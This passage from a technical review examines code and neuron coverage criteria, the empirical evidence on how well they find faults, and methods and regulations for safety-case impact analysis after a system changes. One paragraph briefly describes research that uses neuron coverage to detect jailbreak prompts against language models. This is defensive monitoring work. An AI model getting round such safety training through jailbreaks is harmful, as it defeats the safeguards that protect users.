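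In the main rebuttal, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that experiments should not hold suite size constant. Developers write a test because something is untested, and the suite grows as a result, whereas these experiments fix the number of tests and draw them at random. If coverage works by making people write more tests, then comparing only suites of equal size removes much of the effect. Holmes is a co-author of the rebuttal, as is Rahul Gopinath, whose own 2014 study of 250 Java projects had found a strong correlation between statement coverage and the detection of mutants.

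Their statistical objection concerns large random suites, which find some faults almost every time. If *K* of the *N* available tests detect a fault, a random suite of *n* tests finds it with probability

*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests detect it, so a random tenth of the tests finds it 91% of the time. With so few failures left to explain, even a perfect predictor of detection could reach a correlation of only about 0.56, which a reader would take for a moderate one. This ceiling matters most in studies of whether a suite finds one particular fault. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of mutants caught, so it doesn't apply directly to their numbers, but the objection to fixing the suite size does.

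Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment with 231 real faults that developers had found and fixed. They built suites by adding tests that increased coverage, repeated this 100 times for each fault, and compared the results with random suites of the same size. On average, the coverage-guided suites were more likely to find the fault, so coverage is a decent guide to which test to write next. But when they removed tests from suites that had found the fault, keeping coverage the same, the smaller suites often missed it. This makes coverage a poor guide to which tests can be removed.

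### Tests written to satisfy the criterion

Gay and colleagues studied a practice closer to certification, with four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of the infusion pump. They used a tool called a model checker to find inputs that achieved each kind of coverage, then reduced these to 50 small test suites for each system and criterion. They compared each suite with random tests of the same total length on 250 mutants.

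The table gives the median percentage of planted faults found when the tests check only the program's outputs, which is the usual practice. *Observable MC/DC* is a stricter version of MC/DC in which each condition's effect must also have a path to an output.

| System | MC/DC tests | Random, same length | Observable MC/DC tests | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.1 |
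| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 | 12.1 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 15.4 |

Tests generated to satisfy MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests on all four avionics systems. On the other three systems, random tests did badly because they left much of the code unexecuted.

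In the first cockpit display system, the MC/DC suites found 88.6% of the faults when the tests also checked every internal variable, compared with 18.6% when they didn't. The tests had triggered most of the faults, but later calculations hid the wrong values before they reached an output. The split braking line has the same weakness, since the radar's effect stops at the variable "pedestrian". Observable MC/DC was designed to fix this problem. It largely did so for the avionics systems, but it still left nearly three quarters of the shuttle faults undetected.

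Gay and colleagues also used coverage as a supplement to random testing. They generated 1,000 random tests and kept only those that increased MC/DC. On the avionics systems, these suites found between 0.4 and 5.3 percentage points more faults than purely random suites of the same length, though the smallest difference could be due to chance. On the other three systems, there was almost no difference. The benefit is much smaller than MC/DC's place in the standard suggests, but using the criterion this way did not make the suites worse.

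### Coverage as a search for gaps

DO-178C uses coverage to search for gaps after requirements-based testing, and most of the negative results don't concern that use. Correlation studies compare a suite with 90% coverage to one with 80%, whereas an engineer searching for gaps cares about the 10% that the first suite didn't run. Inozemtseva and Holmes themselves recommend coverage for finding under-tested code, and Gay and colleagues recommend it as a supplement.

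The best direct evidence for this use comes from *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000). Dupuy and Leveson tested about 6,000 lines of C that controlled which way the satellite pointed. They first tested each function against its specification, then measured MC/DC, and then wrote tests for whatever the first round had missed.

Much of the unexercised code handled errors, such as a failed sensor or a clock that jumped backwards. Most of it worked, but a new test with an incorrect reading from a magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field, exposed an error-handling mistake that crashed the program. Some checks in the code were not in the specification, so nobody working from the specification could have written a test for them.

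The most instructive fault concerned the solar paddles. An early version of the software recorded their state as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The developers later switched to four bits, one for each paddle, so "all deployed" became 15. Several places in the code depended on this value, but the dependency was unrecorded and they still compared it with 1. As a result, the software used the wrong physical model of the satellite whenever the paddles were deployed. The simulations looked normal because the two models were similar. Dupuy and Leveson noticed the fault only because, while checking coverage, they found that no test could make the comparison true.

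They also found a problem that decision coverage could have missed, although it turned out to be harmless. MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, because only 11% of decisions had more than one condition. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of testing time.

Dupuy and Leveson studied one small program and had no comparison group that spent the same 40% on, for example, more tests of sensor failures. The search found real faults that testing against the specification had missed, but the study can't show that the search was the best use of the time.

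This defence of coverage also does not apply to companies that generate tests from the code to reach 100%, a practice that Romanski calls a violation of DO-178C. The negative results of Gay and colleagues apply fully to those companies.

### Neuron coverage

Structural coverage is close to useless for a neural network. Processing a single image runs nearly every line of the detector's code, so one test may achieve full statement coverage while exercising almost none of what the network learned.

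*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage* as a replacement. A neuron is one of the small calculations that make up a network, and it counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold. For a set of test inputs *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*:

NCov(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

The numerator counts the neurons that at least one test activates, and the denominator counts all neurons. The formula printed in the original paper has "for all" inputs, which contradicts the paper's own description. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses "there exists" instead. In DeepXplore's example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons when the threshold is 0, so the coverage is 62.5%. A higher threshold would give lower coverage for the same picture, and no requirement determines which threshold is right.

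The DeepXplore method uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It starts with an image that several networks classify in the same way, as class *c*, then adjusts the pixels to increase

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁*F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂*f*ₙ(*x*)

The sum covers every network except *j*, which is picked at random, and *F*(*x*)[*c*] is a network's confidence that the image belongs to class *c*. Raising the sum while lowering the term for network *j* pushes the networks towards disagreeing, and when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The last term is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance these terms.

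This design makes it hard to attribute the errors DeepXplore finds to neuron coverage, since two of the three terms target errors directly. The DeepXplore paper notes that high neuron coverage alone may not induce many erroneous behaviours.

Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts only outputs outside that range. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. *Sign-sign coverage* requires two test inputs for every such pair. Between the two inputs, the condition neuron must change sign, and that change must independently change the sign of the decision neuron. Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a change in value.

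The number of neuron pairs grows quickly, reaching a million for two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) therefore applies the criteria to groups of neurons in large networks.

Neuron coverage differs from MC/DC in what an engineer can learn from an uncovered item. If no test makes C true, she can read that C is the radar's classification and write a test for it, but there is usually no such description for an unactivated neuron, such as neuron 412 in layer 30. DeepXplore notes in a footnote that a neuron can't always be matched to a particular object or property. Without a requirement linked to the neuron, nobody can tell whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the neuron doesn't matter. Neuron coverage therefore can't serve the best-supported use of code coverage.

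### Does neuron coverage predict defects?

It could still be useful if suites with higher neuron coverage found more errors. Three studies of this question came out badly for it.

In the short paper *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li and colleagues (2019) reported preliminary experiments on natural inputs, meaning ones that no algorithm had altered to fool the network. They found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of inputs in it that the network got wrong. They suspected that earlier successes came from the search for deceptive inputs rather than from coverage.

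Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term that raised neuron coverage to existing methods for generating deceptive inputs. The resulting test suites found fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural, and skewed the network's outputs towards a few answers. This is the most damaging of the three results because the researchers raised coverage deliberately instead of looking for a correlation.

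Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier study with a larger network and higher-resolution images. They confirmed that methods guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. However, retraining the network on the errors that the gradient methods found didn't repair the errors that the coverage methods found. The coverage methods therefore find different errors, which is a slight advantage.

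These experiments mostly used image networks, and mostly counted an error when a small change to an image changed the network's output. This is a narrow definition that misses more serious defects, such as a detector having been trained without images of children. The results don't rule out that some activation measure might help find a defect of that kind.

Researchers have continued to propose new criteria despite these doubts. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) accepts that high coverage can't show that a testing method is effective, but proposes a different neuron-based approach. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists criteria based on paths through the network, combinations of neurons, and the internal states of networks that process sequences.

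*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) compared ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The two kinds of prompt produced clearly different neuron coverage, and the researchers used the difference to detect jailbreaks. This is promising for monitoring, but it doesn't establish that a test suite with higher coverage finds more of a model's failures. Simple neuron coverage also probably approaches its maximum quickly in a language model, because a long prompt can contain thousands of tokens and a neuron counts as covered if it crosses the threshold on any of them.

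A developer who offers "98% neuron coverage" as evidence for a safety claim would therefore have to explain why the number matters, and she would find little support for that explanation in the published experiments.

### Coverage of operating conditions and their combinations

Engineers can avoid the problem of meaningless neurons by counting what happens outside the network. There are several ways to do this:

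- *Operating-condition coverage* is the share of listed conditions, such as rain or high beams, that occur in at least one test.
- *Scenario coverage* is the share of listed sequences of events, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van and then stops.
- *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of combinations that occur together in some test. Pairwise coverage counts every pair of values from two different factors, such as high beams with a child.

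An engineer can understand a gap in any of these. If the list of pedestrian types includes "child" and no test has one, she knows which test to add. Such a list would have shown that SMIRK's 0.31% miss rate came from test images of only two adults. A list that included weather would also show that the US rules for the night-braking car provide no evidence about rain, since all the dark tests take place on a dry road.

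Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, whereas testing every pair stays manageable. Suppose each factor has four possible values:

| Factors | All combinations | Pairs of values | Triples of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 160 | 640 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 720 | 7,680 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 3,040 | 72,960 |

At one simulation a second, running every combination of 20 factors would take about 35,000 years. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests, because each test contains many pairs. With ten factors, each test covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720 pairs. At least 16 tests are needed, because any two factors have 16 pairs of values between them and a test can include only one of those.

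Good evidence from ordinary software supports this shortcut. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA system. One or two factors were enough to trigger most failures, and none needed more than six.

Learned components probably follow that pattern less closely. "Dark, wet road, child, 40 km/h" is one cell in the list, but it describes millions of different images, and a detector can handle one of them and miss another. One success per cell is therefore weak evidence. SMIRK's limit, for example, is 7% missed pedestrians. If the true miss rate were 7%, the chance of *m* independent successes in a row would be 0.93ᵐ, which first falls below 5% when *m* is 42. Each test includes only one of the 16 pairs of values for any two factors, so requiring 42 successes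 for every pair takes at least 672 tests. That many tests is practical in a simulator but would be expensive on a test track.

Input coverage also depends on which factors people thought to list. Camera firmware is a dependency of the night-braking result, but it won't be listed unless somebody suspects that it matters. If it is listed, with the old and new versions as its values, pairwise coverage requires a test of the new firmware in the dark. The list is much harder to write for a language model, because its inputs include anything a person can type, and the conditions that matter may include the tools it can use and what happened fifty messages earlier.

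| Criterion | What it counts | Missing link it can expose | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements coverage | Requirements with adequate tests | A requirement with no test, or a required behaviour missing from the code | A behaviour that nobody wrote down |
| Statement coverage | Statements that run | Code with no test or no requirement | A wrong "and" or "or"; code that should exist but doesn't |
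| Decision coverage | True and false outcomes of each decision | An outcome that no test produces | A condition with no effect in any test |
| MC/DC | Conditions that change their decision's outcome on their own | A condition that no test isolates | An omitted condition, a wrong threshold, or an effect that never reaches an output |
| Observable MC/DC | The same, with a path to an output | A condition whose effect the outputs hide | An omitted condition |
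| Neuron coverage | Neurons that exceed a threshold | Possibly an unusual kind of input, though nobody can readily trace it to a requirement | Whether the inputs represent the conditions in the claim |
| Sign-sign coverage and its variants | Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers | An untested interaction inside the network, with the same problem of meaning | The same |
| Operating-condition and scenario coverage | Listed conditions or sequences that occur in a test | A condition in the safety claim with no evidence behind it | A condition missing from the list |
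| Combinatorial coverage | Pairs, triples or larger groups of listed values | Two conditions that no test has combined | An unlisted factor, such as the camera firmware, or a failure that needs more factors than the tests combine |

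## Impact analysis when a system changes

When a system changes, engineers have to work out which earlier test results still apply, because repeating every test after every change usually costs too much. Most methods of change impact analysis follow the trace links from the changed item to the claims and evidence that may no longer hold.

### Following a change through the argument

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid set out the procedure that many later methods build on. They had talked to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, which also funded the work. The engineers' safety cases were long text documents that made it hard to see the knock-on effects of a change, and many of their assumptions had never been written down.

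The procedure starts from a safety case drawn as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims, called goals, sit at the top and split into smaller goals, and the lowest goals rest on items of evidence. Boxes at the side hold the context, such as the operating limits within which a goal is true. The engineers then take five steps:

1. They recognise that something has happened that could matter, such as a redesign, a new regulation, a different use, or operating data that contradicts a prediction.
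2. They mark the items in the diagram that the change directly challenges. These are always requirements, evidence or context.
3. They follow the effects through the argument. Challenged evidence casts doubt on every goal that relies on it, and then on the goals above. Challenged context spreads further, because every goal underneath inherits it.
4. They decide what to repair. They can weaken a claim, restrict the conditions, find new evidence or change the design.
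5. They rebuild the damaged part from the top down until every claim rests on evidence again.

Kelly and McDermid call the first three steps the damage phase and the last two the recovery phase. A repair is also a change, so it goes through the same steps.

Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a nuclear reactor's trip system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency and must respond in less than 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. The engineers then learn that the analysis tool had a flaw. This undermines the 2.7-second claim and possibly the 5-second claim above it. The test result still stands and is well under the 5-second limit, so the engineers could simply accept a weaker argument. Kelly and McDermid think it is probably best to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new answer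 were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would restate the lower claim and leave the 5-second claim unchanged.

Step 3 lists the items that the change could have affected. An engineer then has to decide which ones it did affect. Kelly and McDermid suggest writing down the reason for each "no impact" decision, which is worth doing because nobody can check the decision later without it.

The procedure works well for a retrained pedestrian detector, because the links lead from the detector to its test results and on to the night-braking claim. It fails for the camera firmware, because nothing in the diagram connects the firmware to the miss rate. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a goal structure records only some of the dependencies in a safety case and usually omits those between items of evidence. For example, engineers may use failure rates from a study of individual components to calculate how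 often the whole system fails. If those rates change, somebody has to remember that the calculation used them.

### What 26 approaches can do

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reviews two decades of attempts to automate this work. It covers 65 papers, which describe 26 approaches.

Fifteen of the 26 approaches find only the items that a change affects directly, so the engineer has to trace the wider effects by hand. Eight follow the effects further. The other three skip the analysis and regenerate the affected part of the safety case from templates. According to the reviewers' table, 17 of the 26 can raise false alarms, and most of those that don't work only for particular kinds of change or system.

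Only two approaches put a number on the impact. One treats every change as a new failure rate for a hardware component, which doesn't suit software. The other recalculates confidence in the argument, but its published description doesn't explain how. Cârlan and colleagues also found no approach that handles a changed assumption about the operating environment. When such an assumption changes, an engineer must check every argument that depends on it. (The reviewers took their list of important changes partly from a survey of practitioners, who reported that requirements change most often.)

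The review is better evidence of what these approaches offer than of how well they work. The reviewers compared published descriptions and didn't run the tools on a common set of changes. They use "accuracy" to mean freedom from false alarms, and none of their six criteria covers how many affected items an approach misses, which matters more for safety than false alarms do.

### Why cautious methods raise false alarms

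A trace link usually doesn't record which kinds of change matter. When one linked item changes, an impact analysis method can flag the other or ignore it. An engineer loses some time checking a false alarm, but a missed item can leave a false safety claim in force. A method designed to miss nothing must therefore flag everything it can't rule out, including many items that turn out to be fine.

*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) shows how far engineers can reduce the false alarms. Its example is a car with a powered sliding door. A control unit operates the door only at speeds up to 15 km/h, and an independent switch cuts the door's power above that speed. When the designers decide to remove the switch, the paper's method marks eight items in the safety case for revision and four for rechecking. The engineers can reuse the rest.

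Kokaly and colleagues measure the resulting work in arbitrary units, counting a revision as twice the work of a recheck, and get a total of 48. The total is high partly because the links point to whole sentences, so a claim that mentions both the switch and the speed sensor needs complete revision when only the switch has changed. Linking each component's name separately reduces the total to 28, and the method still flags every affected claim.

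Two of their five other refinements apply fixed rules, one set from logic and the other from ISO 26262. The other three rely on expert judgement, which can be wrong. In one of these, an expert lists the kinds of change each link is sensitive to. Suppose the door software has two states, "open" and "closed", and a programmer adds a third, "stuck". The change doesn't affect a claim about what happens when the door is open, but it does affect a claim about what happens when the door is *not closed*, because "stuck" also counts as not closed. An expert who marks both links as insensitive to new states will suppress a false alarm about the first claim and a real alarm about the second.

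Kokaly and colleagues describe the basic method as sound, meaning that it misses no affected item. This guarantee holds only if the trace links are complete and the model of how the system's parts affect each other is correct. They also note that engineers can't yet use the method to identify when a new component requires new claims.

### Why no such method can flag an unrecorded dependency

Two carmakers could have identical records, with no recorded link between the camera firmware and the test of the detector's miss rate, yet new firmware could change the miss rate at only one of them. A method that works only from recorded links receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If it flags the test for the carmaker whose miss rate changed, it also raises a false alarm for the other.

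To be safe, an impact analysis tool that flags one unlinked pair would have to flag every other unlinked pair as well, and the engineers would be back to retesting everything. A better algorithm for following links can't solve this, because the links are missing. A program that searches the text of the documents might suggest that cameras and images are related, but somebody would have to check each new link it proposed.

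### An illustration with invented numbers

The following example uses invented numbers because the true ones are unknown for most projects. It shows how much an incomplete record can matter and how engineers could look for what is missing.

Suppose a change affects 20 test results, and the record contains each of the 20 links with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that impact analysis flags all 20 results is

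0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each link has a 0.99 probability of being recorded, the chance of flagging everything is 82%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a probability of 0.9974 for each link. A company could truthfully report that it has recorded 95% of its dependencies and still miss something in nearly two out of three changes of this size.

Independence between links is a poor assumption, because many omissions have a common cause, such as a supplier's document that never arrived. In the extreme case, all 20 links are present for 95% of changes and all 20 are absent for the other 5%, so the analysis is either complete or misses every affected result. At the other extreme, exactly one link is missing for each change, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be the missing one. Each link is still present 95% of the time, but the analysis is never complete. So unless engineers know the pattern,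 the chance of a complete analysis could be anything from 0 to 95%. If each link is present 99% of the time, that chance is between 80% and 99%.

Engineers can test the record by repeating some tests that the analysis said they could skip. Suppose the analysis leaves 100 items unflagged, and the change has in fact affected five of them. If the engineers pick 20 of the 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one affected item is

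1 − C(95, 20) / C(100, 20) ≈ 0.68

If a change affects five of 100 items, a team would have to retest 45 of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is affected. A random sample of 20 contains only one of the five on average, so it can reveal a problem but will probably miss most of the affected items, and a single hit should lead to a wider search. Finding none is only mildly reassuring, because even if 12 items were affected, a sample of 20 would miss them all about 6% of the time.

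If the engineers draw each item separately, the chance of finding an affected item stays at 68% even when the affected items are clustered. But retesting in batches often takes less work. Suppose the 100 items are split evenly across 20 test benches, and the engineers rerun everything on four benches chosen at random. If all five affected items are on one bench, the chance of finding any of them falls to 20%. A blind spot shared by all the tests is worse, because no number of retests will find an affected item if every camera in the laboratory still runs the old firmware.

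A third calculation estimates how many dependencies nobody has found. Biologists use it to count fish. Two analysts separately list everything on which the night-braking result depends. The first finds 40 dependencies and the second finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second analyst found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all dependencies, then her 30 are 60% of the total:

*N* ≈ 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

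Together, the analysts found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, which leaves about four unseen. With counts this small, the number unseen could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about nine through chance alone.

The estimate assumes that an analyst is no more likely to find a dependency if the other analyst found it. If both trained as software engineers and neither thinks about suppliers' firmware, they could both miss 30 firmware dependencies. The estimate would still be 50 when the true number was 80, because it covers only what analysts like these could have found. Choosing analysts with different backgrounds helps with the shared blind spot, but if each lists mainly her own specialty, the small overlap makes the estimate too high.

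### What the rules require after a change

Most certification rules require an impact analysis but do not specify how to check that it is complete. They differ in what triggers the analysis and in whether a developer can get changes approved in advance.

Under DO-178C, a company that modifies approved software must reconsider the safety assessment, determine which areas the change affects and verify those areas again. The standard warns that dependencies between components can extend this work beyond the modified code. A new compiler or processor also requires analysis, even if the source code is the same. Engineers may use trace links to find the affected areas, and they may also analyse how data flows through the program. Because data-flow analysis uses the code itself, it can reveal a dependency that nobody recorded. It would probably have found the places in the HETE-2 satellite's software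 that still compared the paddle state with 1. But it can't reveal what a neural network's weights have come to depend on, or any dependency outside the code being analysed.

ISO 26262 requires a formal change request, an analysis of the effects on safety and on the project's documents, and a decision by an authorized person. When a carmaker reuses an existing product, it must also consider whether the product's surroundings have changed. Cârlan and colleagues report that UL 4600, in its 2020 edition, requires engineers to update the safety case after any change to the design or the intended operating environment, and highly recommends tools for the analysis. They add that neither standard prescribes a concrete technique and engineers in industry still do the analysis by hand.

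The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved before making them. Congress created this option in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their expected effects, including how one change might affect another. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan can make those changes without a new submission. For any other change, the manufacturer must decide whether the effect on safety or effectiveness could be significant enough to require one.

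This arrangement has an advantage over ordinary impact analysis because the manufacturer fixes the tests and pass marks before it knows the results. But the plan covers only the changes and effects that people foresaw. If nobody foresaw that retraining would affect a particular group of patients, the agreed tests may not include that group.

The EU AI Act also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system can become its legal provider and take on all the provider's duties.

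CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, tests this definition on invented cases. In the most relevant one, a hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another watches for deterioration afterwards and uses that risk score to set its alarm thresholds. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The change was in the vendor's plan, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the second system was validated with the old scores, so it may now perform worse even though it hasn't been changed.

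As in the camera example, an improvement in one component invalidates the evidence for another. A rule that judges each product separately can miss this even if every vendor complies. CERRE also points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment, which determines how many later changes count as planned. Changes to general-purpose systems such as chatbots are even harder to assess, because these systems generally have no original assessment to compare against.

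These rules do not yet apply in full. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

| Rule | What starts the analysis | What the developer must do | How an unknown dependency could escape |
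|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | A change to approved software, its tools or its hardware | Determine the affected area and verify it again | It runs through something outside the analysed code |
| ISO 26262 | A change request, or reuse in new surroundings | Analyse the effects and get an authorised decision | Nobody thinks the change needs a request |
| UL 4600 | A change to the design or operating environment | Analyse the impact and update the safety case | The analysis follows an incomplete set of links |
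| FDA change control plan | A modification described in the plan | Follow the authorised methods and meet their criteria | The agreed tests don't cover the affected function |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Repeat the conformity assessment | The planned change is in one product and the damage in another |

### Tools that record dependencies for machine learning

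A learned component can change every few weeks, so engineers need to know quickly which evidence is out of date. The simplest aid is a list of everything that went into producing each item of evidence, with version numbers. Jaradat and Graydon, in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, call this list an *input manifest* and propose attaching one to each item. If a result came from version 1.0 of a design and the current design is 1.1, a script can flag the result. If each input has its own manifest, the script can also find indirect dependencies. Jaradat and Graydon hadn't implemented the idea, but programmers have long used the same principle to decide which parts of a program to rebuild. For the night-braking car, the manifest would work as long as somebody included the camera firmware.

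Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, make the safety argument searchable. They studied a factory vehicle that uses a neural network to decide when to brake. Part of its safety case claims that ghost braking (braking when nothing is in the way) is harmless, because any vehicle behind keeps at least its own maximum braking distance. They write this assumption as a logical formula and tag its terms with labels such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the factory buys carts with longer braking distances, an engineer can search for "braking distance", find the assumption and check whether it still holds. A program can sometimes do this check.

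The search depends on the person who tags the evidence and the person who searches for it choosing compatible words. An engineer who searches for "camera firmware" won't find the miss-rate result if the person who tagged it wrote only "detection". Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype and didn't measure how often searches miss relevant evidence. They advise in a footnote that engineers may want to repeat some tests even when every item of evidence appears valid, because the argument may have gaps. If engineers chose those tests at random, this would be the sampling check described above.

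*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir et al., 2024) applies the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework that runs testing and verification tools and stores their results, to a self-parking car. Engineers write the safety argument as a program in which each claim lists its inputs, such as the system, requirements, operating conditions and datasets. When an input changes, the framework automatically finds the claims that use it and reruns their tools. It rechecks the claims that depend on those results only if the results have changed. For example, if a requirement changes but its formal version stays the same, the obstacle detector may not need retesting.

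This saves a lot of testing and removes the risk that somebody forgets a step. An input can still be missing, because people write and validate the programs by hand. Sorokin and colleagues call their experience preliminary and didn't assess whether the individual claims were valid.

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) analyses how a change in the situations a pedestrian detector may meet affects its datasets and performance requirements. This addresses part of the gap that the 2021 review found for changes in the operating environment. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a change affects the safety cases of a whole product family at once, where *n* optional features can produce up to 2ⁿ different products. Its formal definition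 requires the result for each product to match a separate analysis of that product. A proof that an analysis meets this requirement shows that the calculation is right for the model it receives, but not that the model includes every dependency.

The most complete proposal for current AI systems is also the least tested. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework from November 2026, treats the whole configuration as the thing that evidence describes, including prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards as well as the model. Each item of evidence gets a record that states the exact configuration, the components on which the result depends, how critical each one is, and a date by which somebody must review it. The record can also have a firm expiry date. When a component changes, the effect depends on how critical it is and how large the change is:

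| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the result | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Someone checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor | Engineers repeat the test | Someone checks that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens |
| Major | The evidence no longer counts | Engineers repeat the test | Someone checks that the evidence still holds |

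In the paper's invented example, a customer-service agent can issue refunds, and a server is supposed to block any refund above a limit. A major update to the language model invalidates the evidence for that safeguard, so the claim returns to "unresolved" and someone must review the permission to operate. A patch to the prompt doesn't invalidate any evidence. These defaults are Srivastava's suggestions and don't come from data. Experiments are needed to test whether results stay valid after a small edit to a prompt. Many small patches could also add up to a large change, which the framework doesn't model.

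Under R-BED, if a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest. This keeps people from mistaking an empty record for a safe one. But the rule doesn't apply to a record that lists the model and omits the camera firmware, because that record isn't empty.

The expiry date gives better protection because it works even when the list of dependencies is wrong. Suppose the night-braking results expired every 90 days and engineers then repeated the tests on cars with current firmware. A harmful firmware update that arrived at a random time would go unnoticed for 45 days on average, provided the tests could detect the difference. Shorter periods would reduce this delay, but the additional testing would cost more.

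Srivastava acknowledges that the software for these records is a demonstration script, that the example is synthetic, and that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions or whether teams could keep so many records up to date.

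## Audits, surveys and accident reports on missing links

Impact analysis needs a fairly complete record, which engineers have to keep while trying to finish a product. Outsiders rarely get to read these records. The published audits are small, but they found serious gaps even in records that companies had prepared for a regulator.

### Seven projects compared with their guidelines

In 2014, Patrick Rempel and three colleagues compared seven safety-critical software projects with the guidelines for their industries. None fully conformed, and most lacked more than 70% of the types of traceability path that their guideline required.

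The researchers started with the guideline's text and extracted a model from it, which listed the kinds of item a project should have and the kinds that should have links between them. They then compared each project's data with that model. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, his doctoral thesis, breaks the comparison into four steps:

1. Collect the project's items and trace links.
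2. Work out which types of item and link they belong to.
3. Match those types to the ones the project needs. One team's "feature" may be another team's high-level requirement.
4. Look for problems, such as missing paths, redundant links and links that contradict each other.

A missing type of path is a bigger gap than a single missing link. When one requirement in a thousand has no test, somebody probably forgot it, but when a project has no links at all from requirements to tests, nobody set up that part of the record.

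The 70% figure is less dramatic than it looks, because one omission can break several types of path. Suppose a guideline covers high-level requirements, low-level requirements, code and tests, and requires a path between every two of them, which makes six types of path. If a project links high-level requirements to low-level requirements and code to tests, but never links low-level requirements to code, that single omission removes four of the six types, or 67%.

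The researchers could audit only projects whose files they could get, including Gene-Auto, an open-source code generator for embedded systems, and CONNECT, open-source software for exchanging health records. A company certifying an airliner's software doesn't publish its trace data, and its regulator will ask about gaps, so the audit can't provide a failure rate for certified products. If the seven projects had been a random sample, their seven failures would suggest that probably more than 65% of all projects fail to conform, because at 65% the chance of seven failures in a row is 0.65⁷, or about 5%. Some of the links counted as missing may also have existed in a private tool or document that the researchers never saw.

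### What manufacturers sent to the FDA

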